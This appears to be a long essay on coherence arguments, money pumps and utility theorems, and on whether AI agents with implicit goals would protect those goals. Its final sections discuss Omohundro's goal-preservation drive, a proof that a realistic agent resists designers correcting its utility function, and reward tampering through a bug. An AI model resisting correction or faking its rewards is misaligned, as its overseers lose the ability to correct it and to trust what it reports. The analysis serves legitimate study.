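In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a coffee drinker who can taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not a difference of one. When two cups taste the same to her, she prefers the one with less sugar. Otherwise, she prefers the sweeter one. She therefore prefers a cup with one lump (A) to a cup with two (B), B to a cup with three (C), and C to A.

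Suppose she starts with cup A and would pay more than a dollar to swap any cup for one she prefers. A trader offers her C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, and finally A for B and a dollar. She accepts each time and ends up with cup A again, three dollars poorer.

She can escape if she knows about all three offers in advance. She can predict that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would eventually leave her with A and three dollars down. She would rather have C and be only one dollar down, so she stops after the first trade.

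Gustafsson therefore constructs a series of offers that works against people who look ahead. The trader first asks for a dollar to go away and leave her with A. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that, he offers to swap A for C. Working backwards, she sees that she would accept C at the third offer, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first is therefore a choice between B and A minus a dollar. She prefers A minus a dollar, so she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Because her payment ends the series, the argument works even if she would not trust her own judgement after a foolish choice.

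Gustafsson lists what the argument assumes. Each assumption gives a defender of circular preferences something to deny.

| Assumption | A possible way out |
|---|---|
| If she prefers one thing to another, she would pay some small amount for it | She has preferences but never pays to satisfy them |
| She predicts her later choices and takes them into account | She treats each offer separately, though the simpler pump then works |
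| Only the options still open should affect a choice | She makes a plan at the start and keeps to it |
| It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free | She regards the dollar as a reasonable price for having her tastes |
| Preferences that force an irrational choice in one possible situation are irrational in every situation | She will never meet such a trader |
| The series of offers is possible | Some outcomes could not occur in the required order |

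She might also say that "A minus a dollar, when I could have had A for nothing" is a different outcome from "A minus a dollar", and a worse one than B. Gustafsson replies that if people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, no sequence of choices is ever irrational. He would treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. This rules out her reply, but we can't apply his rule without already knowing some of what rationality requires.

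The conclusion is about what it is rational to prefer. Gustafsson says he does not aim to show that preferences without cycles are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to do harm.

### From four axioms to a utility function

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. X ≽ Y means the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means it strictly prefers X to Y. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The axioms apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z.

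| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | The agent can rank any two lotteries, or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Rankings carry over along a chain |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z | Mixing the same third lottery into both does not change the preference |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 | No outcome is so good or so bad that a tiny chance of it always decides the matter |

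The theorem says that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M exactly when Σ<sub>ω</sub> L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ<sub>ω</sub> M(ω)u(ω)

Here L(ω) is the probability that L gives to the outcome ω. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, adds that u is unique up to replacement by au + b, where a is positive. This is why doubling every score in the maze, or adding seven to each, didn't change any choices.

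Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. We can work out her utilities by asking her about lotteries. Let tea have a utility of 1 and milk 0. If she is indifferent between coffee for certain and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of tea and a 30 per cent chance of milk, coffee has a utility of 0.7. We can then use the theorem to predict that she will choose coffee over an even chance of tea or milk, which has an expected utility of 0.5. She need not have any of these numbers in her head, since we derived them from her preferences.

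This is a representation theorem, which shows how we can describe an agent that satisfies the axioms but not whether an agent should satisfy them. Levine calls it by the common name "coherence theorem". Thornley objects to that name because writers on AI safety often cite such theorems for a different claim, that any agent we cannot describe as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose something that is worse, by its own preferences, than another available option. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, refers to such choices. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

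Showing that agents ought to maximize expected utility therefore requires a separate argument for each axiom. Gustafsson offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something that is almost a money pump for continuity.

Even transitivity requires more than the absence of cycles of strict preference. Suppose the coffee drinker now cares only about taste. She is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but still prefers C to A. She has no such cycle, but a trader can still profit if she judges each offer without considering later ones and a cent is enough to break her indifference. Starting from C, he gives her a cent to accept B and another to accept A, then charges her a dollar to get C back.

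Predicting that real agents will satisfy the axioms requires another kind of argument. Levine suggests that competition may remove agents with exploitable preferences. Whether it does depends on how often others exploit those agents and how easily the agents can change, and no theorem about preferences can establish either.

### Testing a finite list of choices

Nobody can ask an agent about every possible lottery, but Afriat's theorem requires only a finite list of purchases, with the prices and budget for each. Andrews also recommends the theorem for testing AI systems.

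Suppose a shopper spends 10 dollars a week on apples and oranges. In the first week, apples cost 1 dollar each and oranges cost 2, and he buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and he buys 4 apples and 2 oranges.

| | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First basket: 2 apples, 4 oranges | 10 dollars (bought) | 8 dollars |
| Second basket: 4 apples, 2 oranges | 8 dollars | 10 dollars (bought) |

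Each week he rejected a basket that would have left him 2 dollars for more fruit. If he always prefers more fruit to less, the first week shows that he prefers the first basket to the second, and the second week shows the opposite.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules this out. A basket x is revealed preferred to y if the shopper bought x when he could have afforded y, or if a chain of such choices leads from x to y. GARP requires that x then cost at least as much as y when he bought y. Afriat proved that a list of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that increases with the quantity of each good explains all of them.

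The theorem also provides a way to check. For each purchase t, let p<sub>t</sub> be the prices and x<sub>t</sub> the basket. The choices pass if we can find numbers u<sub>t</sub> and positive numbers λ<sub>t</sub> such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

u<sub>s</sub> − u<sub>t</sub> ≤ λ<sub>t</sub> p<sub>t</sub>·(x<sub>s</sub> − x<sub>t</sub>)

For the shopper, this requires u<sub>2</sub> − u<sub>1</sub> ≤ −2λ<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>1</sub> − u<sub>2</sub> ≤ −2λ<sub>2</sub>. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>), which is impossible, so no such utility function fits his choices.

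The critical cost efficiency index measures how badly he fails. We count a basket as rejected only if it cost no more than a fraction e of his budget, and look for the largest e that removes the contradiction. Each rejected basket cost 80 per cent of his budget, so his index is 0.8, while consistent choices score 1. A merchant could also profit from the inconsistency by buying each basket in the week when it cost 8 dollars and selling it to him at the other week's prices, making 2 dollars on each.

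If the shopper had bought 6 apples and 2 oranges in the first week, and 2 apples and 6 oranges in the second, he would have passed the test. Each basket would have cost 14 dollars in the week he didn't buy it, so neither choice would have shown which basket he preferred. Many utility functions fit such choices, so a test with only a few budgets may be easy to pass. Andrews also stresses that even an agent that passes every test could have a terrible objective.

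Passing also doesn't show that the shopper could rank every pair of baskets before he chose. He may have had no view about some pairs and just picked a basket.

### Two options that an agent cannot rank

People can choose between two options without having ranked them, so completeness needs a defence even though anyone with two options has to do something. Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap. If a woman is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills, adding an eleventh bill to either pot makes her prefer that pot. If she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may still leave her with no preference. In that case she has a preferential gap, and her preferences violate completeness.

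This test relies on assumptions, including transitivity. A woman could be truly indifferent between the album and the egg, and also between the album and the egg with a dollar, yet prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg without it. Her preferences would be complete but would violate transitivity. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness.

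Suppose the woman does have a gap, and she owns the egg. A trader offers her the album for it. She has no preference, so she might accept. He then offers her the egg back in exchange for the album and a dollar. If the dollar isn't enough to give her a preference, she might accept that too, and she would have paid a dollar for an egg she owned at the start.

Gustafsson grants that this is a poor way to exploit the agent, because nothing forces her to make the second trade. If she keeps the album, the trader has only swapped an album for an egg. So Gustafsson builds a longer series of trades, in which the agent still starts with the egg.

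| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Egg minus 1 dollar | Second offer |
| Second | Egg minus 2 dollars | Third offer |
| Third | Album | Fourth offer |
| Fourth | Album minus 1 dollar | Egg |

The argument works backwards from the fourth offer, which she might accept or refuse because she has a gap between its two results. Accepting the third offer gets her the album. Refusing it could leave her with the album minus a dollar, which is worse, and could not lead to anything she prefers to the album, so Gustafsson concludes that she should accept. At the second offer, the choice is then between the album and the egg minus 2 dollars, and again she might choose either. Accepting the first offer gets her the egg minus 1 dollar. Refusing it could leave her with the egg minus 2 dollars and could not lead to anything she prefers to the egg minus 1 dollar. So she accepts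 the first offer and pays a dollar for an egg she could have kept for nothing.

The argument depends on the principle that she should avoid facing a later choice that could leave her worse off and could not leave her better off. That is sensible advice if somebody else will make the later choice, but here she will make it herself and could decide now not to take the worse option.

Thornley proposes a policy that uses this. Under it, an agent should never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. In the short series, a woman who has given up the egg for the album will not accept the egg minus $1. In the long series, once she has refused the egg minus $1, she will not take the egg minus $2, and once she has refused the album, she will not take the album minus $1. She can therefore refuse all four offers and keep her egg. In 2023, Sami Petersen also proposed a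 choice rule intended to protect agents with incomplete preferences from such losses.

Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as the agent knows what offers are coming and its strict preferences are transitive. If the policy forbade the better of two remaining options because it was worse than something the agent had turned down, then by transitivity the other option would also be worse than what the agent turned down. An agent that looked ahead would have avoided that position.

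The policy works less well for the coffee drinker with circular preferences. If she refuses to pay the trader to go away and also refuses B, the policy forbids her to take C, because she prefers B to C. She keeps A without paying, but she has to turn down a free swap to C, which she prefers to A. The agent with gaps can avoid losing money without turning down anything it prefers to what it has.

Gustafsson rejects such policies because they break his rule that only the options still open should affect a choice. When the woman holds the album and the trader offers her the egg minus a dollar, she can no longer get the egg for free, so Gustafsson thinks that option should not affect her decision. Under Thornley's policy, she cannot accept the offer because she turned down the free egg earlier, though she could accept it if she had found the album in the attic.

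Within a single series of offers, it may be impossible to distinguish a woman who always refuses the offer after giving up the egg from one who has come to prefer the album. But the next time she owns the egg, she may keep it and refuse the album, without any change in her preferences or her policy. An observer who fitted a separate utility function to each occasion might wrongly conclude that her goal had changed.

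Thornley's reply seems to refute the claim that an agent with gaps in its preferences must either lose money or act against those preferences. It does not refute Gustafsson's claim that such preferences are irrational, because he could say that the policy is irrational too. But to accept that, we would have to be more confident that the past should never affect a choice than that a woman can rationally be unable to rank an egg and an album.

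An agent can satisfy completeness without storing a ranking of all its options. Gustafsson compares this to a calculator, which can work out any sum without storing a list of them all. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. A system could therefore satisfy all four axioms without storing its preferences or its utility function.

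This dispute also affects the case for the other axioms because, as Thornley notes, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Those arguments do not apply to agents whose preferences have gaps. The argument against circular preferences does not assume completeness, so it is unaffected even if Thornley is right.

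## Whether coherence arguments constrain an implicit goal

We found that coffee had a utility of 0.7 for the tea drinker by asking her which lotteries she would accept. We can't ask the table program in the maze such questions, so an observer who attributes preferences to it has to infer them from its moves and decide which outcomes it was choosing between. That decision largely determines how much the axioms can rule out.

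### A utility function for every policy

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) supposes that an observer knows a system's whole policy, so that she can say which action a it would take after any history h. She can then write down this utility function:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Under U, the system earns one point at every step. A system that ever acted differently would miss a point, so the policy maximizes U, whatever the policy is. The table program earns six points for its six moves, and a mouse that runs in circles earns a point for each step.

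Shah gives three examples of systems that fit a utility function in this way but do not seem to have goals: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions. No trader could exploit them, since it is hard to say what they would mind losing. They could even be intelligent in a sense, since the robot might contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its twitching. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a system, but points out that this is a fact about builders and does not follow from the axioms.

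Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still helps someone who already has beliefs and preferences choose under uncertainty, but it is much less useful to an observer. Most of its axioms concern lotteries, so in a world without chance they require little more than transitive preferences. The observer can meet that requirement by ranking the history that happened above those that did not.

We can excuse the coffee drinker with circular preferences in the same way. She prefers one lump of sugar (A) to two (B), two to three (C), and three to one. She swapped A for C, C for B and B for A, and paid a dollar each time. If we count "A received in exchange for B" as a different outcome from "A kept", we can rank her outcomes, from best to worst, as A received in exchange for B, then B, then C, then A kept. This ranking has no cycle, and she paid three dollars to move from the worst outcome to the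 best. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives a more ordinary example. A woman who buys a ticket to Paris and another ticket home ends up where she started with less money, but the airline has not exploited her if she wanted to see Paris.

### When two outcomes count as the same

How much transitivity constrains an agent's choices depends on how the options are described. If an agent chooses once from each pair of three options, it can do so in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so transitivity rules out a quarter of them. With ten options there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion possible patterns of choice. Only about 3.6 million of these, or one in ten million, are free of cycles, so an agent that chose at random would almost certainly violate transitivity. But if an option counts as a different outcome whenever its alternative changes, no outcome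 occurs in more than one pair, and all 35 trillion patterns satisfy transitivity.

Transitivity therefore constrains an agent's choices only if somebody defines the outcomes before looking at the choices, rather than defining them to fit. Even then, it requires only that the agent have some ranking of the ten options, and does not favour any of the 3.6 million patterns over the others.

A stored goal can help determine which results count as the same outcome. The searching program's objective depends only on whether a route reaches the exit and how many moves it takes, so an engineer can see that two routes of equal length to the exit are the same outcome under that objective. The table program contains no such objective, so the observer has to supply her own list of outcomes.

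The philosopher John Broome proposed a rule for drawing up such lists. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains it with Broome's example of Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay home. His preferences are circular, but they make sense if "staying at home like a coward" and "staying at home" are different outcomes.

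Broome saw that anybody could use this defence. Filipović imagines an investor named Herb, who wants only the highest return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb could also insist that holding Fiat shares is a different outcome when the alternative is Renault than when it is Volkswagen. Broome therefore lets us separate two outcomes only if the difference between them could give a rational person a reason to prefer one to the other. Cowardice gives Maurice a reason to care how he came to be at home, so being at home can count as two outcomes for him. Herb's return doesn't depend on which company he turned down, so holding Fiat shares is a single outcome and his preferences are circular. The coffee drinker is in Herb's position if she cares only about taste and sugar, because a cup tastes the same however she came by it. Gustafsson's rule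 for her case gives the same verdict for nearly the same reason.

The rule is harder to apply when the reason is less respectable than cowardice. In a variant that Filipović discusses, Maurice knows that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether this makes staying at home two different outcomes, we would have to know whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse. That depends on whether it is rational for Maurice to care about feeling silly, which was the original question.

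This problem is worse for machines. Most people have a rough sense of what another person can sensibly care about, but it is not clear what a chess program can sensibly care about, let alone a neural network. An observer who applies Broome's rule to a network has to judge for herself what is worth wanting, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer needed normative assumptions to tell goals from mistakes.

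Filipović would rather give up fine-grained redescriptions and accept that requirements like transitivity hold in some areas of life and not in others. He offers this as an option and does not claim to have proved it. The view suits some machines well. If a program trades shares and its owner counts only the money, every dollar has the same value regardless of what the program gave up for it, and a circle of losing trades is a fault. A conversation or a work of art may have no such agreed unit, and circular choices there may not be a fault.

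### Snapshots and simple utility functions

One proposed remedy is to let utility functions rank only states of the world at a single moment, regardless of how those states came about. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) tests this on a traveller who pays 50 dollars to go from San Francisco to San Jose, 50 to go on to Berkeley and 50 to return to San Francisco. If her utility function ranks whole histories, she may simply like round trips. But suppose it ranks only states, and she could have stayed in any of the cities. Suppose also that each city has a fixed worth to her, which includes the worth of whatever she can do from there. San Jose must then be worth at least 50 dollars more than San Francisco, Berkeley at least 50 more than San Jose, and San Francisco at least 50 more than Berkeley. San Francisco would have to be worth at least 150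 dollars more than itself, so no utility function of this kind fits her choices.

The remedy excludes her, but it also excludes some reasonable goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world can show whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier years may be lost or forged. Shah suggested the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and who would not be satisfied if he played only the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. No theorem requires an agent to care about snapshots instead of histories, and Ngo knows of no compelling argument that capable agents will.

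Ngo's other difficulty is that the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because she is older and remembers San Jose. Strictly speaking, each trip gives her a new outcome, so once again there is no cycle. We can restore the cycle by counting only cities and money, as people normally do. But the axioms don't require us to ignore other details, and an agent that cared immensely about the pattern of static on a television screen would violate none of them. Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad thrust of the argument.

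We could instead keep defining utility over histories but allow only simple utility functions. Shah expects an agent that stores its utility function to behave in a goal-directed way most of the time, because a stored function has to be fairly simple and simple functions seem likely to produce such behaviour. An implicit goal doesn't have to be simple, because it isn't stored, but an observer can impose a limit by refusing to attribute long utility functions to the agent.

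How well this works depends on the system. A function that rewards a chess program for each of its moves would need an entry for every position, so "win the game" is far shorter. In the small maze, however, the table has only eight entries with four possible moves each. A function that rewards exactly those moves needs only about 16 bits for them, which is not much longer than a description of the exit. The agent that always picks "A" is a harder case. It was one of Shah's examples of a system without a goal, yet it maximizes a very short utility function that gives one point for every action starting with "A". Requiring simplicity therefore rules out complicated arbitrary goals but not simple ones like this.

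### Whether losses push agents towards coherence

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but doesn't think this makes coherence inconsequential. It might make some behaviour more common without ruling any out. She also thinks that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent really has, so an agent can be incoherent even if some utility function fits everything it has done. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. They behave the same way for now, but the second couple will probably drive off once the argument is over.

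Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It accepts an upgrade to 7 dollars that adds morning classes, then a one-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays 6 dollars a week for a membership with extra classes they can't attend. The program may have wanted exactly this series of deals. But if it contains separate preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change.

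Grace describes three ways such waste could lead to more coherent agents. An agent may notice the problem and reform itself, its designers or a selection process may favour versions that waste less, or coherent agents may outcompete the others. She expects a reformed agent to resemble the old one. If it used to be indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will probably settle on a price of about twelve, and it is unlikely to acquire an unrelated goal such as riding a dolphin. It should also get more done, just as a company achieves more under one chief executive than under three who take turns and reverse each other's policies. She therefore thinks reform will usually make agents more goal-directed, though she presents this as a set of plausible hypotheses.

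This reply depends on preferences being distinct from behaviour, and Grace admits in a footnote that she is not sure what should count as a preference. She suggests looking for whatever tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances, but this again describes behaviour and requires a list of outcomes. So her reply does not answer Ngo's main objection, that it is unclear what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer. Ngo notes that the theorems define coherence for hypothetical choices between lotteries at a single moment, and he finds no satisfactory way to extend the definition to an agent's observed behaviour over time. He prefers to speak of goal-directedness, which is more openly a matter of judgement.

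Of Grace's three routes, self-reform seems the least likely for an agent whose goal is implicit. A program with only three rules could carry out the coffee drinker's three trades. It would lose three dollars a round, but it would have no preference for the loss to frustrate and no step that could detect it. Its owner could detect the loss because she counts dollars. Grace agrees that the wishes of an agent's makers and competition for resources would probably put similar pressure on an agent without preferences. Coherence then becomes a real constraint, because the owner's accounts define the outcomes independently of how the program chooses.

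It is still a weak guide to the program's eventual goal. The owner can stop the loss by reversing any one of the three rules, and each reversal saves the same three dollars. If she reverses the choice of C over A, the program will act as if it liked one lump best. Reversing A over B makes it favour two lumps, and reversing B over C makes it favour three. Pressure towards coherence can therefore change a goal as well as make it consistent.

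Nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Grace points out that hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution have not made people coherent on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people violate independence. AI Impacts allows that the pressure may be so weak that it is often irrelevant. Competition does not necessarily remove incoherence either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Laibson and Yariv on how competitive markets can protect people whose preferences violate expected utility theory, and work by von Widekind on how such preferences can survive evolution.

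They also draw on an argument by the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) that behaving as an expected utility maximizer has considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. Being safe from money pumps is useful only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. Such a person could often use lies, threats or better information instead, which the axioms don't protect against. The effort of making an agent's preferences consistent could also go into teaching it more about, for example, the stock market.

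Bales's argument also applies to an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose the designer has the coffee drinker's circular preferences and makes the successor's preferences consistent by reversing the preference for C over A. The successor will then pay to give up C for A, which the designer considers a change for the worse.

Company boards show that an organization can do well without full coherence. Suppose three directors rank three plans in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards vote anyway, presumably because few people can exploit the cycle or because voting has other advantages. Bales still thinks pressure toward coherence may bring AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility, particularly in situations that they often meet and in which somebody is likely to exploit them.

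Coherent choices can be too hard to compute. A hiker deciding which of 30 things to pack can make 30 separate decisions if the value of each item doesn't depend on the others. If it does, she may have to compare more than a billion combinations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a result by Camara (2022) that an agent can work out choices that satisfy the axioms in a reasonable time for some simple classes of utility function, but has to approximate for a large class of others. If it insists on satisfying the axioms in those cases, it might have to give up even approximately maximizing its original utility function.

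An agent of limited power may therefore have to choose between being coherent and pursuing its original goal. A network whose behaviour violates the axioms may be pursuing a complicated goal as well as it can, and a perfectly consistent network may have replaced such a goal with an easier one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even without these limits, knowing that a system maximizes expected utility reveals little about what it will do. They cite Shah, Ngo and Bales for the point that even an "agent" that does nothing fits this description. Proofs of more specific results, such as when maximizers seek power, usually need further assumptions about the utility function. To predict a system's goals, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would study how people train it, what its algorithms do, or which kinds of system are profitable.

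They also don't think a rational agent has to rank everything. They note that many decision theorists require only that the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without contradicting itself. They describe locally coherent agents, such as tools, which serve different aims in different contexts. People are somewhat like this when they apply different priorities as parents and as employees. We might find a utility function that fits such an agent well in each context but none that fits it in all of them, so a test in one context would be a poor guide to its goals in another.

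### Coherence at a time and constancy over time

The axioms apply to an agent's preferences at a single moment. Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires the agent to have the same utility function later. Someone may change her goals on purpose, or because of blackmail or brain damage, and be perfectly coherent before and after. (He does expect very capable agents to value keeping their utility functions, but that is a claim about what they would want, and the axioms do not imply it.)

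A change of goal can still cost an agent money. Suppose a woman has a ticket to a football match on Saturday. On Monday she would rather go to the opera that day, but on Wednesday she will prefer the match. Her preferences satisfy all four axioms on each day. If she does not foresee the change, a trader can charge her a dollar on Monday to swap her ticket for an opera ticket and another dollar on Wednesday to swap it back.

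If she foresees the change, she will turn down the first swap because she knows she would later reverse it. The trader can still profit if she starts with the opera ticket. He announces that on Wednesday he will offer her a football ticket for the opera ticket and a dollar, and on Monday he offers to cancel this plan for a dollar.

| What she does | What she has on Saturday |
|---|---|
| Pays on Monday to cancel the offer | Opera, minus 1 dollar |
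| Refuses on Monday, accepts on Wednesday | Football, minus 1 dollar |
| Refuses both times | Opera |

On Monday she predicts that she would accept on Wednesday, so she thinks she can choose only between the first two rows, and she pays. But the third row is also available, and she prefers it to the first on both days.

The scheme works only if her preferences on the two days conflict about the same Saturday. If she wants the opera this week and football next week, the trader has nothing to exploit. The trader must also be able to deal with her on Monday and make a credible offer for Wednesday. She must also be unable or unwilling to commit herself. If she could decide on Monday to refuse the later offer and stick to that, she would keep her ticket and her dollar, but on Wednesday she would be acting against her preferences that day.

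She is also safe if her preferences change only because she learns something. Suppose she has always wanted to go to the match if Saturday is dry and to the opera if it rains, and the forecast comes out on Wednesday. Her utility function stays the same when she swaps her ticket, though an observer might think her goal has changed. On Monday she would not pay to cancel the trader's offer, because she would accept it on Wednesday only if the forecast gave her a good reason to.

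Losing the dollar may not show that she is irrational. The philosopher Brian Hedden denies that rationality requires a person's preferences at different times to fit together. On his view, we should assess her Monday and Wednesday preferences separately, and both are rational. Her loss is then like one that two people with different tastes might suffer because neither can commit the other to a plan. Someone who thinks that a rational person must be able to carry out her plans will disagree. But even if Hedden is wrong, the argument at most gives an agent a reason to avoid or manage conflicts between its present and future preferences, which does not prove that its goals will last.

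*Contra "Strong Coherence"* criticizes the common assumption that a capable system will maximize a single fixed utility function over states of the world. The post argues that such a function predicts the behavior of people and animals badly, and that they are better described as having values that influence their decisions in particular contexts. It labels much of this as low-confidence speculation, but its criticism is consistent with the theorems, none of which shows that the utility function must be fixed.

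An observer can always say that a woman who prefers the opera on Mondays and football on Wednesdays has had one goal all along, which is to favour each on its day. Shah's construction gives every deterministic system an unchanging utility function over histories, so if any such function may count as a goal, no deterministic system's goal ever drifts. Asking whether a goal lasted through a run is meaningful only if someone has said beforehand which outcomes at different times count as the same. A tester who wants to know whether a shopkeeping program still pursues profit after ten weeks must first decide that a dollar earned in the tenth week counts for as much as one earned in the first.

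## Whether an agent would protect a goal it does not store

The coherence axioms allow an agent to have one utility function today and another tomorrow, but the agent may have its own reason to prevent the change. Suppose somebody offers a forest warden a pill that would make her want to sell the timber. If she took it, she would sell the trees and enjoy the money. But she decides based on what she wants now, which is for the trees to stand, so she refuses.

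The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, which he calls drives, unless something counteracts them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) explains why one of these drives is to preserve the utility function. If a mutation or a malicious arsonist gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, the agent would work against everything it had wanted. It therefore has a strong reason to guard against such changes.

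Omohundro allows some exceptions. An agent might delete parts of a very long utility function to save storage, if it expects never to need them. It might add a desire for revenge and reveal this to rivals to deter attacks. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that criminal systems might accept law-abiding terms in their utility functions to avoid imprisonment. In each case, the agent changes its goal because doing so serves the original goal better.

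Omohundro allows that designers may at first encode a system's goals "implicitly in some complicated way", buried in an algorithm. But he argues that a system with some ability to predict the effects of its actions will realize that later versions of it will also modify themselves. For those changes to serve its present goals, it must make those goals clear. He therefore expects it to study itself, write its goals down as a utility function and protect that function.

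This prediction has two weak points. First, it assumes that the agent would write its goals down as a utility function. Omohundro argues that the agent could otherwise be exploited, but *AI prediction case study 5* objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximizer. Second, the implicit goal itself has to make the agent want to write it down, and some implicit goals do not. For example, the chess program that brings out its queen because of its search order and scoring routine would do nothing to stop its designer from changing either.

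### How an agent judges a change to its own goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turn Omohundro's argument into mathematics and look for cases where it fails. In their model, with each action the agent does something in the world and chooses the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. It can make any such change at any time.

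Their example is a chess program that submits its moves as text. Because of a bug, it can also submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose it plays one game a day, a win is worth 1, and each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before. The program wins 60 per cent of its games when it tries and 5 per cent when it moves at random, as we assume it would after submitting the command. If it keeps its goal, it can expect a total of 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.6 × 10 = 6. The value it gives the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

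| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Use the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that it will go on playing as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, taking into account how the command will change its play | 6 | 1.05 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command, because it will then count every day as a perfect success. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might use the command by accident. The realistic agent does not use the command, because it foresees that it would play today's game properly and then stop trying, which is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 1.05.

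Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function. They prove this for one policy change at a time. Suppose a candidate for the next policy would choose a worse action after some input. The agent gives every input a positive probability, and the candidate cannot do better than an optimal policy after any other input. Adopting it would therefore lower the expected total utility, so an agent that chooses optimally will not adopt it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code that chooses the same actions.

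The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. A program that always opens with its king's pawn could replace itself with a version that plays terribly after any other opening. Its results would not suffer until someone forced it to open differently. A goal can therefore survive self-modification but become less stable across situations. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard software to make it report wins. And it implies that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its original utility function.

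The theorem does not require the agent to store its utility function. Everitt and colleagues define an agent by its policy, so an enormous lookup table could meet the conditions if its entries were optimal, including those for situations in which it could rewrite itself. People sometimes protect their goals in a similar way. A former gambler may take a route home that avoids the casino out of habit, without thinking about what an evening there would do to his savings.

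The difficulty is explaining how the right entries would get into the table. A designer could calculate them, or training could produce them if careless changes had often led to failure. The eight-entry table for the maze has no entry for rewriting itself, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### What the agent has to know about itself

An agent that has no such habits must work out which changes to avoid. Suppose the searching program and the table program each run through the maze ten times. The builder has again opened the four-move route through the dead end, but a magnet on that route changes the ten points in the searching program's objective to minus ten, starting with the next run.

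Given the new map, the searching program calculates that the short route is worth six points and the long one four. It takes the short route and spends the other nine runs avoiding the exit. This earns six points in total by its original objective, while ten trips by the long route would have earned 40. The best plan is to take the long route nine times and the short one on the last run, for 42 points, because the goal needs no protection after the last run. The table program takes the long route every time, but its goal survives only by luck, because its table happens to have no entry that leads into the dead end.

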